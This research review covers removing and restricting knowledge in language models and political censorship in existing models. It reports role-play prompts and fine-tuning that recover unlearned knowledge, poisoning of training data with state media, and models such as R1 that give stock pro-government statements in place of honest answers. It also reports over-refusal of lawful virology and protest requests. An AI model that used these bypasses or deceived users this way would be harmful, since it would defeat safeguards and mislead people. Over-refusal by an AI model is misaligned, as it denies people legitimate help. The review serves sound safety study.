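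The main test used a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 14 billion weights. Its score on hazardous biology fell from 79.2% to 17.9%. Guessing would be expected to score 25%, but the model scored lower because refusals counted as failures. Its average on general biology, virology and non-science subjects fell only from 79.7% to 74.2%. When Lee and colleagues trained the model to refuse without also teaching it the hazardous answers, its hazardous biology score fell to 1.9%, but its average on the other subjects fell to 47.9%.

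They also asked questions without answer options and had AI judges assess what the models wrote.

| Model | Hazardous questions refused | Responses to hazardous questions with usable dangerous detail | Virology questions answered correctly | Virology questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5% | 45.0% | 34.3% | 0% |
| Token Inoculation | 87.9% | 6.9% | 29.5% | 30.1% |
| Refusal training alone | 94.7% | 3.5% | 21.7% | 48.2% |
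| Unlearning by representation misdirection | 0.4% | 13.8% | 24.7% | 0% |

The unlearned model hardly ever refused. It mostly gave wrong answers, some of which still contained procedures, quantities or other details that an attacker could use. The model with refusal training alone released the least amount of dangerous detail, but it also refused the largest share of ordinary virology questions. The model with Token Inoculation refused fewer of them, but it still refused three in ten, which would annoy virologists.

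Lee and colleagues think their method is more selective because the model retains the hazardous knowledge it is trained to withhold. To test this, they varied the share of correct answers among the hazardous examples from 30% to 100%. Models that retained more hazardous knowledge tended to be better at refusing only the hazardous questions. The correlation was moderate (0.54 across 24 training runs), but it is consistent with the warning about blind spots.

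Users could not unlock the model by typing the marker into a question, and refusals rose slightly when they tried, from 86.3% to 88.8%. The marker works at the start of the model's answer, where only the operator's software can write. An operator could presumably insert it there for a virologist after checking their identity.

The experiments used models with at most 14 billion weights, far smaller than the leading ones, and the results varied. On a version of Llama with 8 billion weights, the score on hazardous knowledge fell only to 30.2%, while the average on the other subjects fell from 71.9% to 56.2%. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that scoring sentences by their resemblance to keywords is crude.

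### One model, two levels of access

Anthropic already offers one underlying model at two levels of access, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through verification programmes.

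When the first pair came out in June 2026, Fable's safeguards passed questions on some topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that the safeguards would catch some harmless requests, and put the share of affected sessions at under 5%. Less than three months earlier, the company had considered such a model too disruptive for all but a handful of organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The safeguards therefore let the public use a model that Anthropic might otherwise have withheld.

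A developer can also adjust safeguards much faster than it can retrain a model. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the filter Anthropic added during the US export ban blocked the technique behind the ban "in over 99% of cases". In August, the company cut Fable's biology blocks by about 85% because they were stopping too many harmless questions, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Virology and toxicology remained restricted, so a doctor treating a poisoned patient might still have trouble getting an answer.

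Safeguards can hinder people who never ask about anything dangerous. The blogger paddo points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026) that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. The safeguards had reacted to tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Users can also mistake the effects of safeguards for a change in the model. When Fable 5 returned in July, many thought Anthropic had made it less intelligent, until an outside benchmarking firm showed that the weights were unchanged and that a filter was sending the hardest tasks to Opus.

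### When people object to the model knowing

Restricted access, like a filter, doesn't help someone who objects to the model having the information at all. Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi (2025), in *Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget?*, question whether unlearning serves the ethical aims its developers claim for it, such as privacy and respect for artists' rights. They distinguish between never having known something, forgetting it imperfectly, and knowing it but not acting on it. Restricted access belongs in the last and weakest category.

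Aslam and colleagues compare this approach to a state that records its citizens' movements and promises never to use the records. Citizens could reasonably reply that the state shouldn't have the records at all, however good the promise. Aslam and colleagues also reject the claim that full removal is too much to ask. Nobody can demand that a friend erase an embarrassing memory, because people can't do that, but a developer can retrain a model. Stability AI did so for version 2.0 of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, leaving out explicit pictures but not the work of artists who had objected to its use.

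This is a good argument against applying the sixth view to personal data and artists' work. It has little force for a pathogen protocol, because no one's privacy is at stake and the public's concern is what people do with the protocol. Aslam and colleagues want developers to state which kind of forgetting they aim for and why a stronger kind would cost too much. People would then at least know what they were getting.

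### Published weights

The main objection to restricting access is that it fails for open-weight models, because anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards. Lee and colleagues designed Token Inoculation for closed models and excluded attackers who have the weights from their threat model. Bogen and colleagues write that an open-weight model can't enforce filters by itself, so every company that builds on it has to supply its own.

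Supporters could respond by asking developers not to publish the weights of models with dangerous abilities. A few companies would then control those models, and outsiders would find them harder to examine. The restriction would also have to apply to developers everywhere, or others would soon publish similar models. Anyone who stole a closed model's weights would still get all the knowledge the developer had chosen to keep in it.

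The other response is to concede the point and allow developers to remove knowledge from open models before publishing them, as Moonshot did with hacking data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The view would then apply only to closed models, and the case for removal from open ones would depend on whether the knowledge stays removed. This seems more realistic, although it gives up the claim that nobody should remove knowledge from a general model.

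### Who runs the gate

Even with a closed model, somebody has to decide who gets access. For Mythos, Anthropic mainly decides, though it worked with the US government when it first released Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. The verification programmes are for organisations. Howard Morland, the freelance writer who worked out how a hydrogen bomb functions, would probably not have qualified, and an independent security researcher or a small clinic abroad might not either. The June export ban also showed that a government can shut people out by nationality.

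Restricting access has some advantages over deleting knowledge. The knowledge stays in the model, so a court or new management could restore access without retraining. The restrictions are also easier to measure when two versions of one model can be compared, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

In other ways, restricted access is a better tool for a censor than deletion. A government that has knowledge of a massacre deleted from a model loses that information too, at least when it uses the same model. With restricted access, officials could consult the full version while everyone else got refusals. People who apply for access also have to identify themselves, which may be reasonable if they want a pathogen protocol but could be dangerous if they want to read about a protest.

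Like the removal methods, Token Inoculation works on any subject, so someone could replace its keywords with the names of dissidents. Aslam and colleagues ask how to stop powerful actors from using unlearning to create "digital amnesia", and the same question applies to a marker. The sixth view therefore still needs a rule about which subjects a developer may restrict, and it would have to borrow one from the other five views, such as the human rights test.

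### Applying restricted access to the four requests

The pathogen protocol suits this view best, provided the model is closed. Verified vaccine researchers could use everything the model knows, while the model would refuse to give the public the protocol and would also refuse some harmless questions about ordinary virology. The operator would have to check applicants carefully, because a single dishonest applicant could copy the protocol and pass it on.

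Nobody should need permission to read about the 1989 Tiananmen killings, and a model's developer would refuse to delete knowledge of them. If it gave in to pressure from the Chinese government, it could restrict the subject only for users in China and lift the restriction later, though that would still be censorship.

Satire of a religion would stay in the model too. Users could choose whether to allow it, so believers would not have to see it and satirists could still use the model to write it. This would do nothing for believers who object to the satire existing at all.

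The man with the old conviction would have reason to distrust restricted access. If the developer kept his record and released it only to verified users, the first to apply might be employers, landlords and background-check companies, those he least wants to have it. A filter that applied to everyone would suit him better.

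## Whether removal can be confined to hazardous knowledge and made to last

Removing a pathogen protocol from a model is easiest to defend if the model keeps ordinary virology and nobody can restore the protocol. If the removal also takes out virology, vaccine researchers lose a useful tool, and if an attacker can reverse the removal in an afternoon, that loss brings no security benefit. But a method that removes a protocol precisely and lastingly might work just as well on knowledge of a massacre, so good technical results also make the power to remove knowledge more dangerous.

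Researchers test a removal by measuring how much other knowledge the model loses and how much fine-tuning it takes to restore what was removed. They usually count the fine-tuning in tokens, the words and word fragments a model reads. Their models are far smaller than commercial ones, because testing a removal made before or during training requires training a model from scratch, usually several times.

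### Filtering out weapons biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on text from which they had filtered biology relevant to weapons. They started from 24,453 documents collected by the makers of WMDP, a benchmark published in 2024. WMDP became a common test of unlearning, but it is a poor one because always picking the longest answer scores 46% on its biology questions. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that models could answer from the options alone.

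A language model extracted keywords from the documents. Any training text with two or more of these keywords went to a classifier, a small program trained on expert-labelled examples to distinguish weapons-related biology from general biology. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and dropped every text with two or more keywords, about 8% of the main training set.

The filtered models did no better than guessing when they had to rate each possible answer separately. They showed no clear loss on tests of reading, common sense and 53 subjects outside biology. O'Brien and colleagues caution that discarding so much text may have effects that standard tests miss.

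The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of biology text they had removed. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of this, whereas earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred. One earlier safeguard, circuit breaking, trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity on harmful text. It failed even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles.

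The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that someone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. They expect attackers to have more trouble finding suitable text. WMDP cost more than $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous material would be harder to obtain. This obstacle would not stop someone from restoring removed history, because anyone can find memoirs of 1989.

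Filtering also didn't stop a model from using information supplied by the user. When the researchers put a passage containing the answer before each question, filtered and unfiltered models both did well. Circuit breaking helped with this, but no defence they tested worked against fine-tuning and supplied passages combined.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual medical tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. For the same loss of medical ability, this did less damage to other abilities than removing whole documents. With token filtering, learning medicine took their largest models 7,000 times as much computation.

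### Setting weights aside for deletion

Inaccurate labels limit how well a filter works. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of hazardous documents, but that only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous.

Shilov and colleagues' alternative, Selective Gradient Masking, lets the model learn the target but confines it to weights that the developer can delete. They tried to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights that they trained on English Wikipedia. In each layer, they reserved 64 of 4,096 processing units for biology, along with one of the 32 attention heads, which relate words in a text to one another. Training then treated three kinds of article differently:

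- Articles labelled as biology changed only the reserved weights.
- For a tenth of the other articles, the researchers switched the reserved weights off, so that the model learned to work without them.
- The remaining articles, which might contain some unlabelled biology, could change any weight.

After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

The method still works when some labels are missing because unlabelled text on the target subject mostly changes the reserved weights anyway. Shilov and colleagues measured this by removing Spanish from a model with 64 million weights, trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. Larger models showed less of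 this leakage, but even the largest was tiny by commercial standards.

Deleting biology also reduced the model's general knowledge, by about as much as training with 5% less computation would. On medicine, chemistry and environmental science, the model did worse than one trained without the biology articles, but better than one trained without articles on any of these subjects. It needed 92 million tokens of biology to relearn the subject, compared with 85 million for the model that had missed only the biology articles and 13 million for a model altered after training by representation misdirection.

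With Selective Gradient Masking, a developer can also get two models from one training run by keeping a copy from before the deletion. Shilov and colleagues suggest giving that copy to trusted users such as medical researchers.

### Training against a subject

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression. They ranked web documents by how medical they were and removed the highest-ranked ones, which made up 20% of the text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they applied one step of gradient ascent on the most medical quarter of the removed text, which made the model worse at predicting it.

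Their largest model had about 1 billion weights. To attack it, they fine-tuned it on medical papers from PubMed until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. The table compares four methods at this size by how much they increased the loss on correct answers to test questions, relative to the unfiltered model, before the attack.

| Method | Increase in loss, medicine | Increase in loss, biology | PubMed tokens needed to recover |
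|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Filtering individual tokens | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, then representation misdirection | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.15 million |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2.09 million |

Suppressing knowledge during training made the model need over 20 times as much fine-tuning to recover it as filtering alone did, and damaged its knowledge of biology only slightly more. Before the fine-tuning attack, the model treated with representation misdirection scored lowest on medical questions, so its removal looked the most successful. But it recovered with less than a tenth of the text that the suppressed model needed.

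The advantage over filtering alone grew from about 3 times in the smallest model (113 million weights) to about 20 times in the largest. If this trend continued, suppression would be very strong in commercial models, but nobody has shown that it continues. The protection was weak in absolute terms, since 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of the tokens used to train the largest model.

This figure isn't directly comparable with the 305 million tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance*, which tested whether models could answer biology questions. Glarou and Jaggi counted tokens only until a model could predict medical papers, and fine-tuning on such papers probably teaches a model their style as well as their content. On medical questions, the suppressed model still did worse than the filtered one after a longer attack.

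### What unlearning leaves behind

Changes to a finished model work less well, and the knowledge may be recoverable without fine-tuning. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?*, tested six unlearning algorithms on facts about invented authors and real celebrities, and also examined a published model that was supposed to have forgotten Harry Potter. They scored each answer by how much of the correct answer it contained, with a maximum of 1.

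In one test, the researchers trained a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights to refuse questions about 30 celebrities. Its score on questions about ten of them fell from 0.79 to 0.46. When they then told the model to play an absolutely obedient agent, the score rose to 0.81. The same instruction raised the Harry Potter model's score from 0.57 to 0.78, although that test had only 35 questions.

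Reversing a question was sometimes enough to recover the removed knowledge. When asked who the headmaster of Hogwarts was, the Harry Potter model answered that there was no such character, but when asked who Albus Dumbledore was, it identified him as the headmaster of Hogwarts.

The algorithms were better at removing knowledge of the invented authors, which the model had learned from a small set of texts that the researchers also had. Chen and colleagues conclude that knowledge from a model's original training is the hardest to remove, especially when nobody has the original texts. Stronger unlearning could also break the model. After one attempt to make it forget ten invented authors, a model answered a question about a father's occupation with a string of Ts.

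Even a small removal can affect unrelated facts. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports that unlearning one simple fact in a model with about 1 billion weights caused about 8% disruption even to distant facts. Yet the forgetting only partly carried over to languages with similar words and hardly at all to Russian or Portuguese. Removing an event from a model this way would therefore require repeating the work in many languages, with more damage each time.

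### Lawful subjects as stand-ins

The experiments on removal during training targeted Spanish, biology and medicine because researchers can study and publish these openly, and because small models know too little about weapons for a useful test. *Deep Ignorance* targeted a subject closer to weapons, but still a fairly harmless substitute. The results show that a developer can remove much of a broad, lawful subject while leaving most other knowledge in place, but they don't establish that the methods would keep a determined group from getting real weapons knowledge out of a large model. O'Brien and colleagues say their filtering procedure can be applied to other subjects.

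The evidence that removal lasts is weaker for kinds of writing than for facts. O'Brien and colleagues found that models another team had trained on text filtered for toxic content did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suspect that filtering works on precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not on general tendencies such as writing insults. Satire of a religion seems closer to a tendency, so filtering may not work well on it either.

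### Whether an event is harder to remove than a protocol

No one appears to have tested whether a well-known historical event is harder to remove from a model than a technical protocol. The nearest test is probably *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), which covers unlearning across languages and includes topics defined by recent events. It uses only topics that emerged after its model was released, so that the model was unlikely to contain information about them already. It therefore doesn't test the removal of an event that has appeared in books, speeches and news reports for decades.

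The killings of 1989 should be much harder to unlearn than the old conviction from a single newspaper article, because models seem to retain facts better when their training data repeats them often. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) trained small models on 10,000 invented biographies, repeating some ten times as often as others, and then made the models unlearn where the people worked. The models stopped answering direct questions about both groups. But when given the beginning of a biography to continue, the smallest model did about 20 percentage points better on employers from the frequently repeated ones. Krishnan and colleagues found a similar pattern in OLMo, a model with 7 billion weights and public training data, which forgot rarely mentioned capital cities faster and more completely than frequently mentioned ones.

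Knowledge of an event also survives in texts about other subjects. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) built a model with 1 billion weights that can forget any one of about 6 million Wikipedia articles. In each layer, every article activates 500 shared processing units and its own random selection of 100 units from a pool of 8,000. Facts from a single article tend to collect in that article's selection, while facts from many articles collect in the shared units. When the researchers switched off one article's selection, the model lost most of the facts found only in that article and kept those it had also learned elsewhere, much as if they had retrained it without the article.

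Switching off an article on the 1989 killings would therefore leave what the model had learned from biographies of Chinese leaders, histories of the Cold War and articles on other protests. A developer could instead group all these texts under one topic, but only before training. Ghosal and colleagues have no method for requests that don't match the original groups. When they tried two ordinary unlearning methods on single articles, both damaged related facts about as fast as the target.

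Attempts to keep whole periods of history out of a model suggest how much can leak through a filter. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion weights that was meant to be trained only on text from before 1931. An earlier version with 7 billion weights contained knowledge of Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal. The larger one also contained some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such knowledge can get in through wrongly dated documents or modern introductions and footnotes in old books.

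Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, applied an earlier cutoff to a model with 7.2 billion weights. They measured the probability it assigned to descriptions of events from 1700 to 2025, and found that the probability was lower for events after 1913. An ordinary modern model showed little such change. A developer can therefore remove a great deal of history by discarding everything written after a certain date, but Luo and colleagues consider it difficult to eliminate leaks completely. The method also discards more than a century of science and literature, so it is unsuitable for removing one event from a modern model.

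An event might in some ways be easier to remove than a dangerous protocol, because a keyword filter can find its names, places and dates, whereas a protocol shares most of its vocabulary with ordinary virology. If Selective Gradient Masking works on history as it did on Spanish, a developer would not need to find every mention of the event, because the model would mostly store what it learned from unlabelled passages in the same deletable weights. That is only a guess, since a language is much easier to separate from other text than an event is.

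I think this evidence suggests that an event is harder to remove cleanly but not necessarily harder to suppress. A censor may not mind if a model also forgets related protests and politicians, or if an expert with the weights can recover the story, since most users would never try. A safeguard against weapons has to withstand the few people most determined to defeat it, so a removal too weak for that purpose could still keep knowledge of a massacre from most of a model's users.

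### Decisions made before anyone can test the model

Removal before or during training generally lasts longer than unlearning afterwards. In Ghosal and colleagues' Harry Potter experiment, ten steps of fine-tuning reversed the effects of an ordinary unlearning method. The model they had designed for unlearning relearned the books about as slowly as a model never trained on them. A developer who plans to publish weights therefore has good reason to decide before training starts what to remove.

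That is also when outsiders can see least, because regulators and customers don't yet have a model to test. Selective Gradient Masking at least produces a complete version for comparison, but only the developer has it. Suppression during training also requires someone to select the documents that serve as negative examples, and outsiders would not see that choice.

By August 2025, several leading developers had said that they filtered harmful material from training data. O'Brien and colleagues found that none gave precise details of what they had removed, how much, or how they had judged the result. Moonshot's later disclosures about Kimi K3.1 Pro were more detailed.

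Filtering mistakes are also expensive to correct. If a filter removes too much virology, the developer can fine-tune the model on the missing papers, but Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that this may work less well than including them from the start. The alternative is to train the model again. If developers had to disclose removals only when they release a model, the disclosure would come after they had spent most of the training money.

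## Whether today's models already carry political restrictions, and where they come from

Outsiders can't watch a developer filter its training data, but they can test the finished model. Several teams have done this with political subjects and found models that refuse some requests or answer them in a government's favour, though it is much harder to tell why the models do this.

### Ten models and ten governments

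In March 2026 the Oversight Board put seven political requests to ten models from six companies. The requests concerned five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). For each place the Board chose four targets, such as a named leader or the government as a whole, and made every request five times. It wrote in English from Australia, where none of the restrictive laws applies, and switched off the cloud services' optional content filters. This produced 13,524 responses.

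Two of the requests were for critical material, a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. On average, the models refused 14% of these requests for the permissive places and 34% for the restrictive ones. The Board also counted a flyer or poem as a refusal if it praised its target or stayed neutral. The table shows the results for eight of the ten models.

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
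|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.2 was about equally cautious with everyone. Google's two models behaved quite differently from each other, so a single company policy is unlikely to explain the results.

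A country's laws don't fully explain the refusals either. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but none against Xi Jinping, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or the king of Thailand. But Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, which refused many flyers about those three, wrote every one against President Erdoğan, although Turkey prosecutes people for insulting him. Taiwan, where people are free to criticise their government, had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places, above one of the restrictive countries.

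The gap was also confined to critical material. Models declined to give a political opinion 41% of the time for both groups of countries and refused nearly all requests to justify or satirise violence. The Board tested few prompts and only one language, and says it cannot determine the cause of the gap.

### Four ways in

A political restriction can get into a model in at least four ways, and each should leave somewhat different traces.

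| Cause | How it happens | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate restriction | The developer trains or instructs the model to avoid a subject | Refusals or stock answers on one government's sensitive subjects, in several languages |
| Training data shaped by a state | The model learns from text that a government wrote, promoted or censored | Answers that favour the government more in its own country's language |
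| Caution learned in safety training | The model applies lessons about danger to lawful political requests | Refusals that mention risk and concern many countries |
| Inheritance | The developer trains the model on another model's answers | A restriction that the model lacked before that training |

These causes can combine. For example, a Chinese developer might train a model on censored text, restrict it further to satisfy the authorities, and then use its answers to train a smaller model.

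### Restrictions that developers chose

The case for deliberate restriction is strongest for Chinese models. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events that China had censored on social media. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

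Some answers were worse than refusals because they were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

Pan and Xu considered other explanations. If gaps in Chinese-language training data caused the refusals, the models should refuse mainly in Chinese. They did refuse somewhat more in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. If the cause was Chinese developers' weaker technology or different customers, their models should also do badly on milder questions, but the difference between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 subjects that the Chinese government lets people discuss. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model released before China's rules on generative AI took effect, refused least,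 although its academic origins might explain that.

This makes deliberate compliance the most plausible main cause, but Pan and Xu stress that they have not shown a causal link. The evidence is also ageing, since they wrote the questions in June 2023 and seven of the nine models date from that year.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested newer models in a way that separates political restriction from general caution. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the names of the cities and the government. One version was set in Beijing and Shanghai, another in Washington and Atlanta, and a third in the invented cities of Kingsport and Fairhaven. The Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse the version set in China, which general caution about politics would not explain.

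The Chinese models also objected more to requests to organise people than to requests to criticise the government, and refused some requests to organise peaceful activity in the government's support. This resembles censorship on Chinese social media, where censors allow much criticism but suppress posts that could lead to collective action.

In a broader but less conclusive comparison, Liu and colleagues found that the gap in refusal rates between Chinese and American models was 18.4 percentage points larger for political requests than for other harmful ones. But dividing the same eight models into two groups at random would produce a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time. The difference disappeared when they left out two of the American models, GPT-4o and Gemini. The results of studies that only compare average refusal rates by country of origin therefore depend heavily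 on which models they include.

Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, examined DeepSeek-R1, whose weights anyone can download. They took topics from 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet and collected questions about those topics from Reddit, Twitter and a language model. They discarded any question that at least one of three American models treated as harmful, and kept those that R1 censored. This left 10,030 questions that other developers' models would answer and R1 would not.

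That total doesn't show how often R1 censors, because the selection kept only its failures. Naseh and colleagues therefore wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects. R1 censored every question on 66 of the subjects.

In 97% of the 10,030 cases, R1 skipped its usual written reasoning and gave a stock statement that supported China's position. It openly refused in 3%. A test that counted only refusals would have missed almost all of these cases. R1 behaves this way even when people run it on their own computers, so the restriction is in the weights.

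### Party slogans about Australia

Even a deliberate restriction can spread beyond its intended subject. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Bratislava research institute CEIAS, describes a test in which four Chinese models answered the same 40 questions about 36 countries and Taiwan. When Kimi K2.5 was asked how Australia views the international order, its answer soon moved to the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party and the party's wish for "a shared future for mankind".

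These answers depended on the topic rather than the country's relationship with China. On the ten topics with the most such answers, Chinese political messaging replaced much of the answer in 24% of cases in English and 59% in Mandarin. The difference between languages varied greatly by model. GLM-5 went from 8% in English to 62% in Mandarin, while Qwen 3.5 was at about 14% in both.

The exact percentages are uncertain because an AI model scored the answers, each question was asked only once in each language, and the test used an intermediary service whose hosts may add their own instructions. But training meant to control what Kimi says about China probably made it recite slogans whenever a question sounds political, since it is hard to believe that Moonshot wanted its model to be useless on Australian foreign policy.

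### State media in the training data

A government can also influence models that it doesn't regulate. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) makes this case through six linked studies.

They began with CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models, and compared its Chinese documents with about 730,000 news articles that the Chinese government had scripted or distributed through a political education app. Some 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part, shared long passages with those articles, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer that excluded those sites would still take in most of the material.

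Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues looked for signs that the companies' models had memorised text from state media. They gave the models the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from that text. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases correctly, at least as high a rate as for common phrases from the Chinese web.

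To test how scripted articles affect a model, researchers further trained a 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2, which had been trained on little Chinese text. After 6,400 scripted articles, its answers to questions in Chinese about China's government were more favourable than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Unscripted articles from state-controlled media and ordinary Chinese web text had weaker effects. After 64,000 scripted articles, the model's description of China changed from an autocracy to a democracy.

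If the same thing had happened in commercial models, their answers should be more favourable to the Chinese government when the question is in Chinese than when it is in English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers, one to a question asked in Chinese and one to a question asked in English. Both answers were in the same language, and the assistants didn't know which language each question had been in. They judged the answer to the question asked in Chinese more favourable 75% of the time. When the questions had nothing to do with China, they picked that answer about half the time. An AI judge found the same pattern in other models, with figures of 69% for Claude Sonnet, 84% for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus. Questions from real users gave similar results.

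Waight and colleagues compared 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. The less free a country's press was, the more models tended to favour its government when questioned in that language.

The Llama experiment is the only one of the six studies that shows cause and effect, and it may exaggerate the effect, because articles added at the end of training could influence a model more than the same articles scattered through trillions of words. The other studies' results are consistent with the explanation but could have other causes, as Waight and colleagues acknowledge. Those studies also mostly measured how favourable the answers were, so they provide little evidence about why a model would refuse to write a flyer.

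*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) offers evidence that political bias can come from post-training, the stage in which a developer turns a model that only continues text into a chatbot. Bladon and Bent compared seven small open-weight models before and after this stage. They gave each model invented disputes, such as one country shooting down another's aircraft, and had it choose which country had acted more justifiably. Before post-training, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was practically neutral towards China. Afterwards it favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1. Six of the seven models moved in the direction one would expect from the developer's home country or region.

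Only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China, though, and the untrained versions may have had preferences that a forced choice between two countries didn't reveal. The two papers are also easier to reconcile than Bladon and Bent's title suggests. Waight and colleagues show that state media can shift a model, while Bladon and Bent suggest that much of the slant in some finished models comes from later training. That slant need not be deliberate, because a developer may use thousands of sample answers and ratings from people who never meant to express a view about China.

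### Caution in the wrong place

Developers train models not to put people in danger, and models may apply this training to political requests that endanger nobody. The Oversight Board's results contain several signs of this. Models refused requests for protest flyers more often than requests for limericks. When they advised against protesting in restrictive countries, 57% of their explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive countries, though such explanations are unreliable. A warning about risk makes sense for someone in Riyadh but not for a user in Brisbane, who can lawfully march against the Saudi government.

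Excessive caution might also explain the result for Taiwan. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests for critical material about Taiwan's authorities, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places. The model may treat Taiwan as a delicate subject because so much writing about it concerns a possible war. It could also have learned Beijing's sensitivities from its training data, and the Board's test can't show which explanation is right.

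In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish safety refusals from censorship. They gave seven models 3,600 politically sensitive prompts, many of them provocative. Then they extracted the topic of each prompt and asked whether the model could answer questions about it. GPT-4o's refusal rate fell from 37% to 7%, and Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 32.5% to 0.9%. Most of these refusals therefore seem to have been caused by the wording or the task rather than the topic. But agreeing to take questions about a topic is weak evidence, because the model might still refuse a specific question.

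Yadav and colleagues single out a smaller Llama model as a censor because its refusal rate on neutral questions was still 27%, down from 63%. That rate is weak evidence because it excludes the 87% of neutral questions to which the model gave irrelevant or nonsensical replies.

### What one model teaches another

Developers often train a small model on answers written by a larger one, a practice called distillation. If the larger model avoids a subject, the smaller one might learn to do the same.

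Naseh and colleagues put their 10,030 questions to six smaller models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, and the models censored only 0.15% to 0.30% of their answers. DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, censored about 13%, and most of its outright refusals concerned the 1989 killings. The smaller models may censor less because DeepSeek trained them on few censored answers.

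A few censored examples can be enough to teach a model to censor a subject. Naseh and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 ordinary examples and 30 censored answers about Taiwan. The model then censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and the censorship spread to other Chinese political subjects. Its scores on mathematics and science tests barely fell, so a developer that tested only for useful skills would not have noticed the censorship.

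Other results suggest that DeepSeek's distilled models did inherit some political restrictions. Cyberey and Evans found that some of these models skipped their reasoning on most questions that the Chinese Communist Party would dislike. Yadav and colleagues found that the largest distilled model, which DeepSeek built from Llama 3.3, refused 11.8% of neutral questions about political topics, compared with 0.9% for Llama 3.3 itself. Naseh and colleagues tested the same distilled model and found almost no censorship. They had excluded questions that American models flagged as harmful, which may explain part of the disagreement.

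Distillation may transmit stereotypes as well as politics. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) reports that distilled models produced stereotypes in 10.5% of responses to ordinary prompts, versus 4.9% for comparable models without distillation.

### What a rule about deliberate edits would miss

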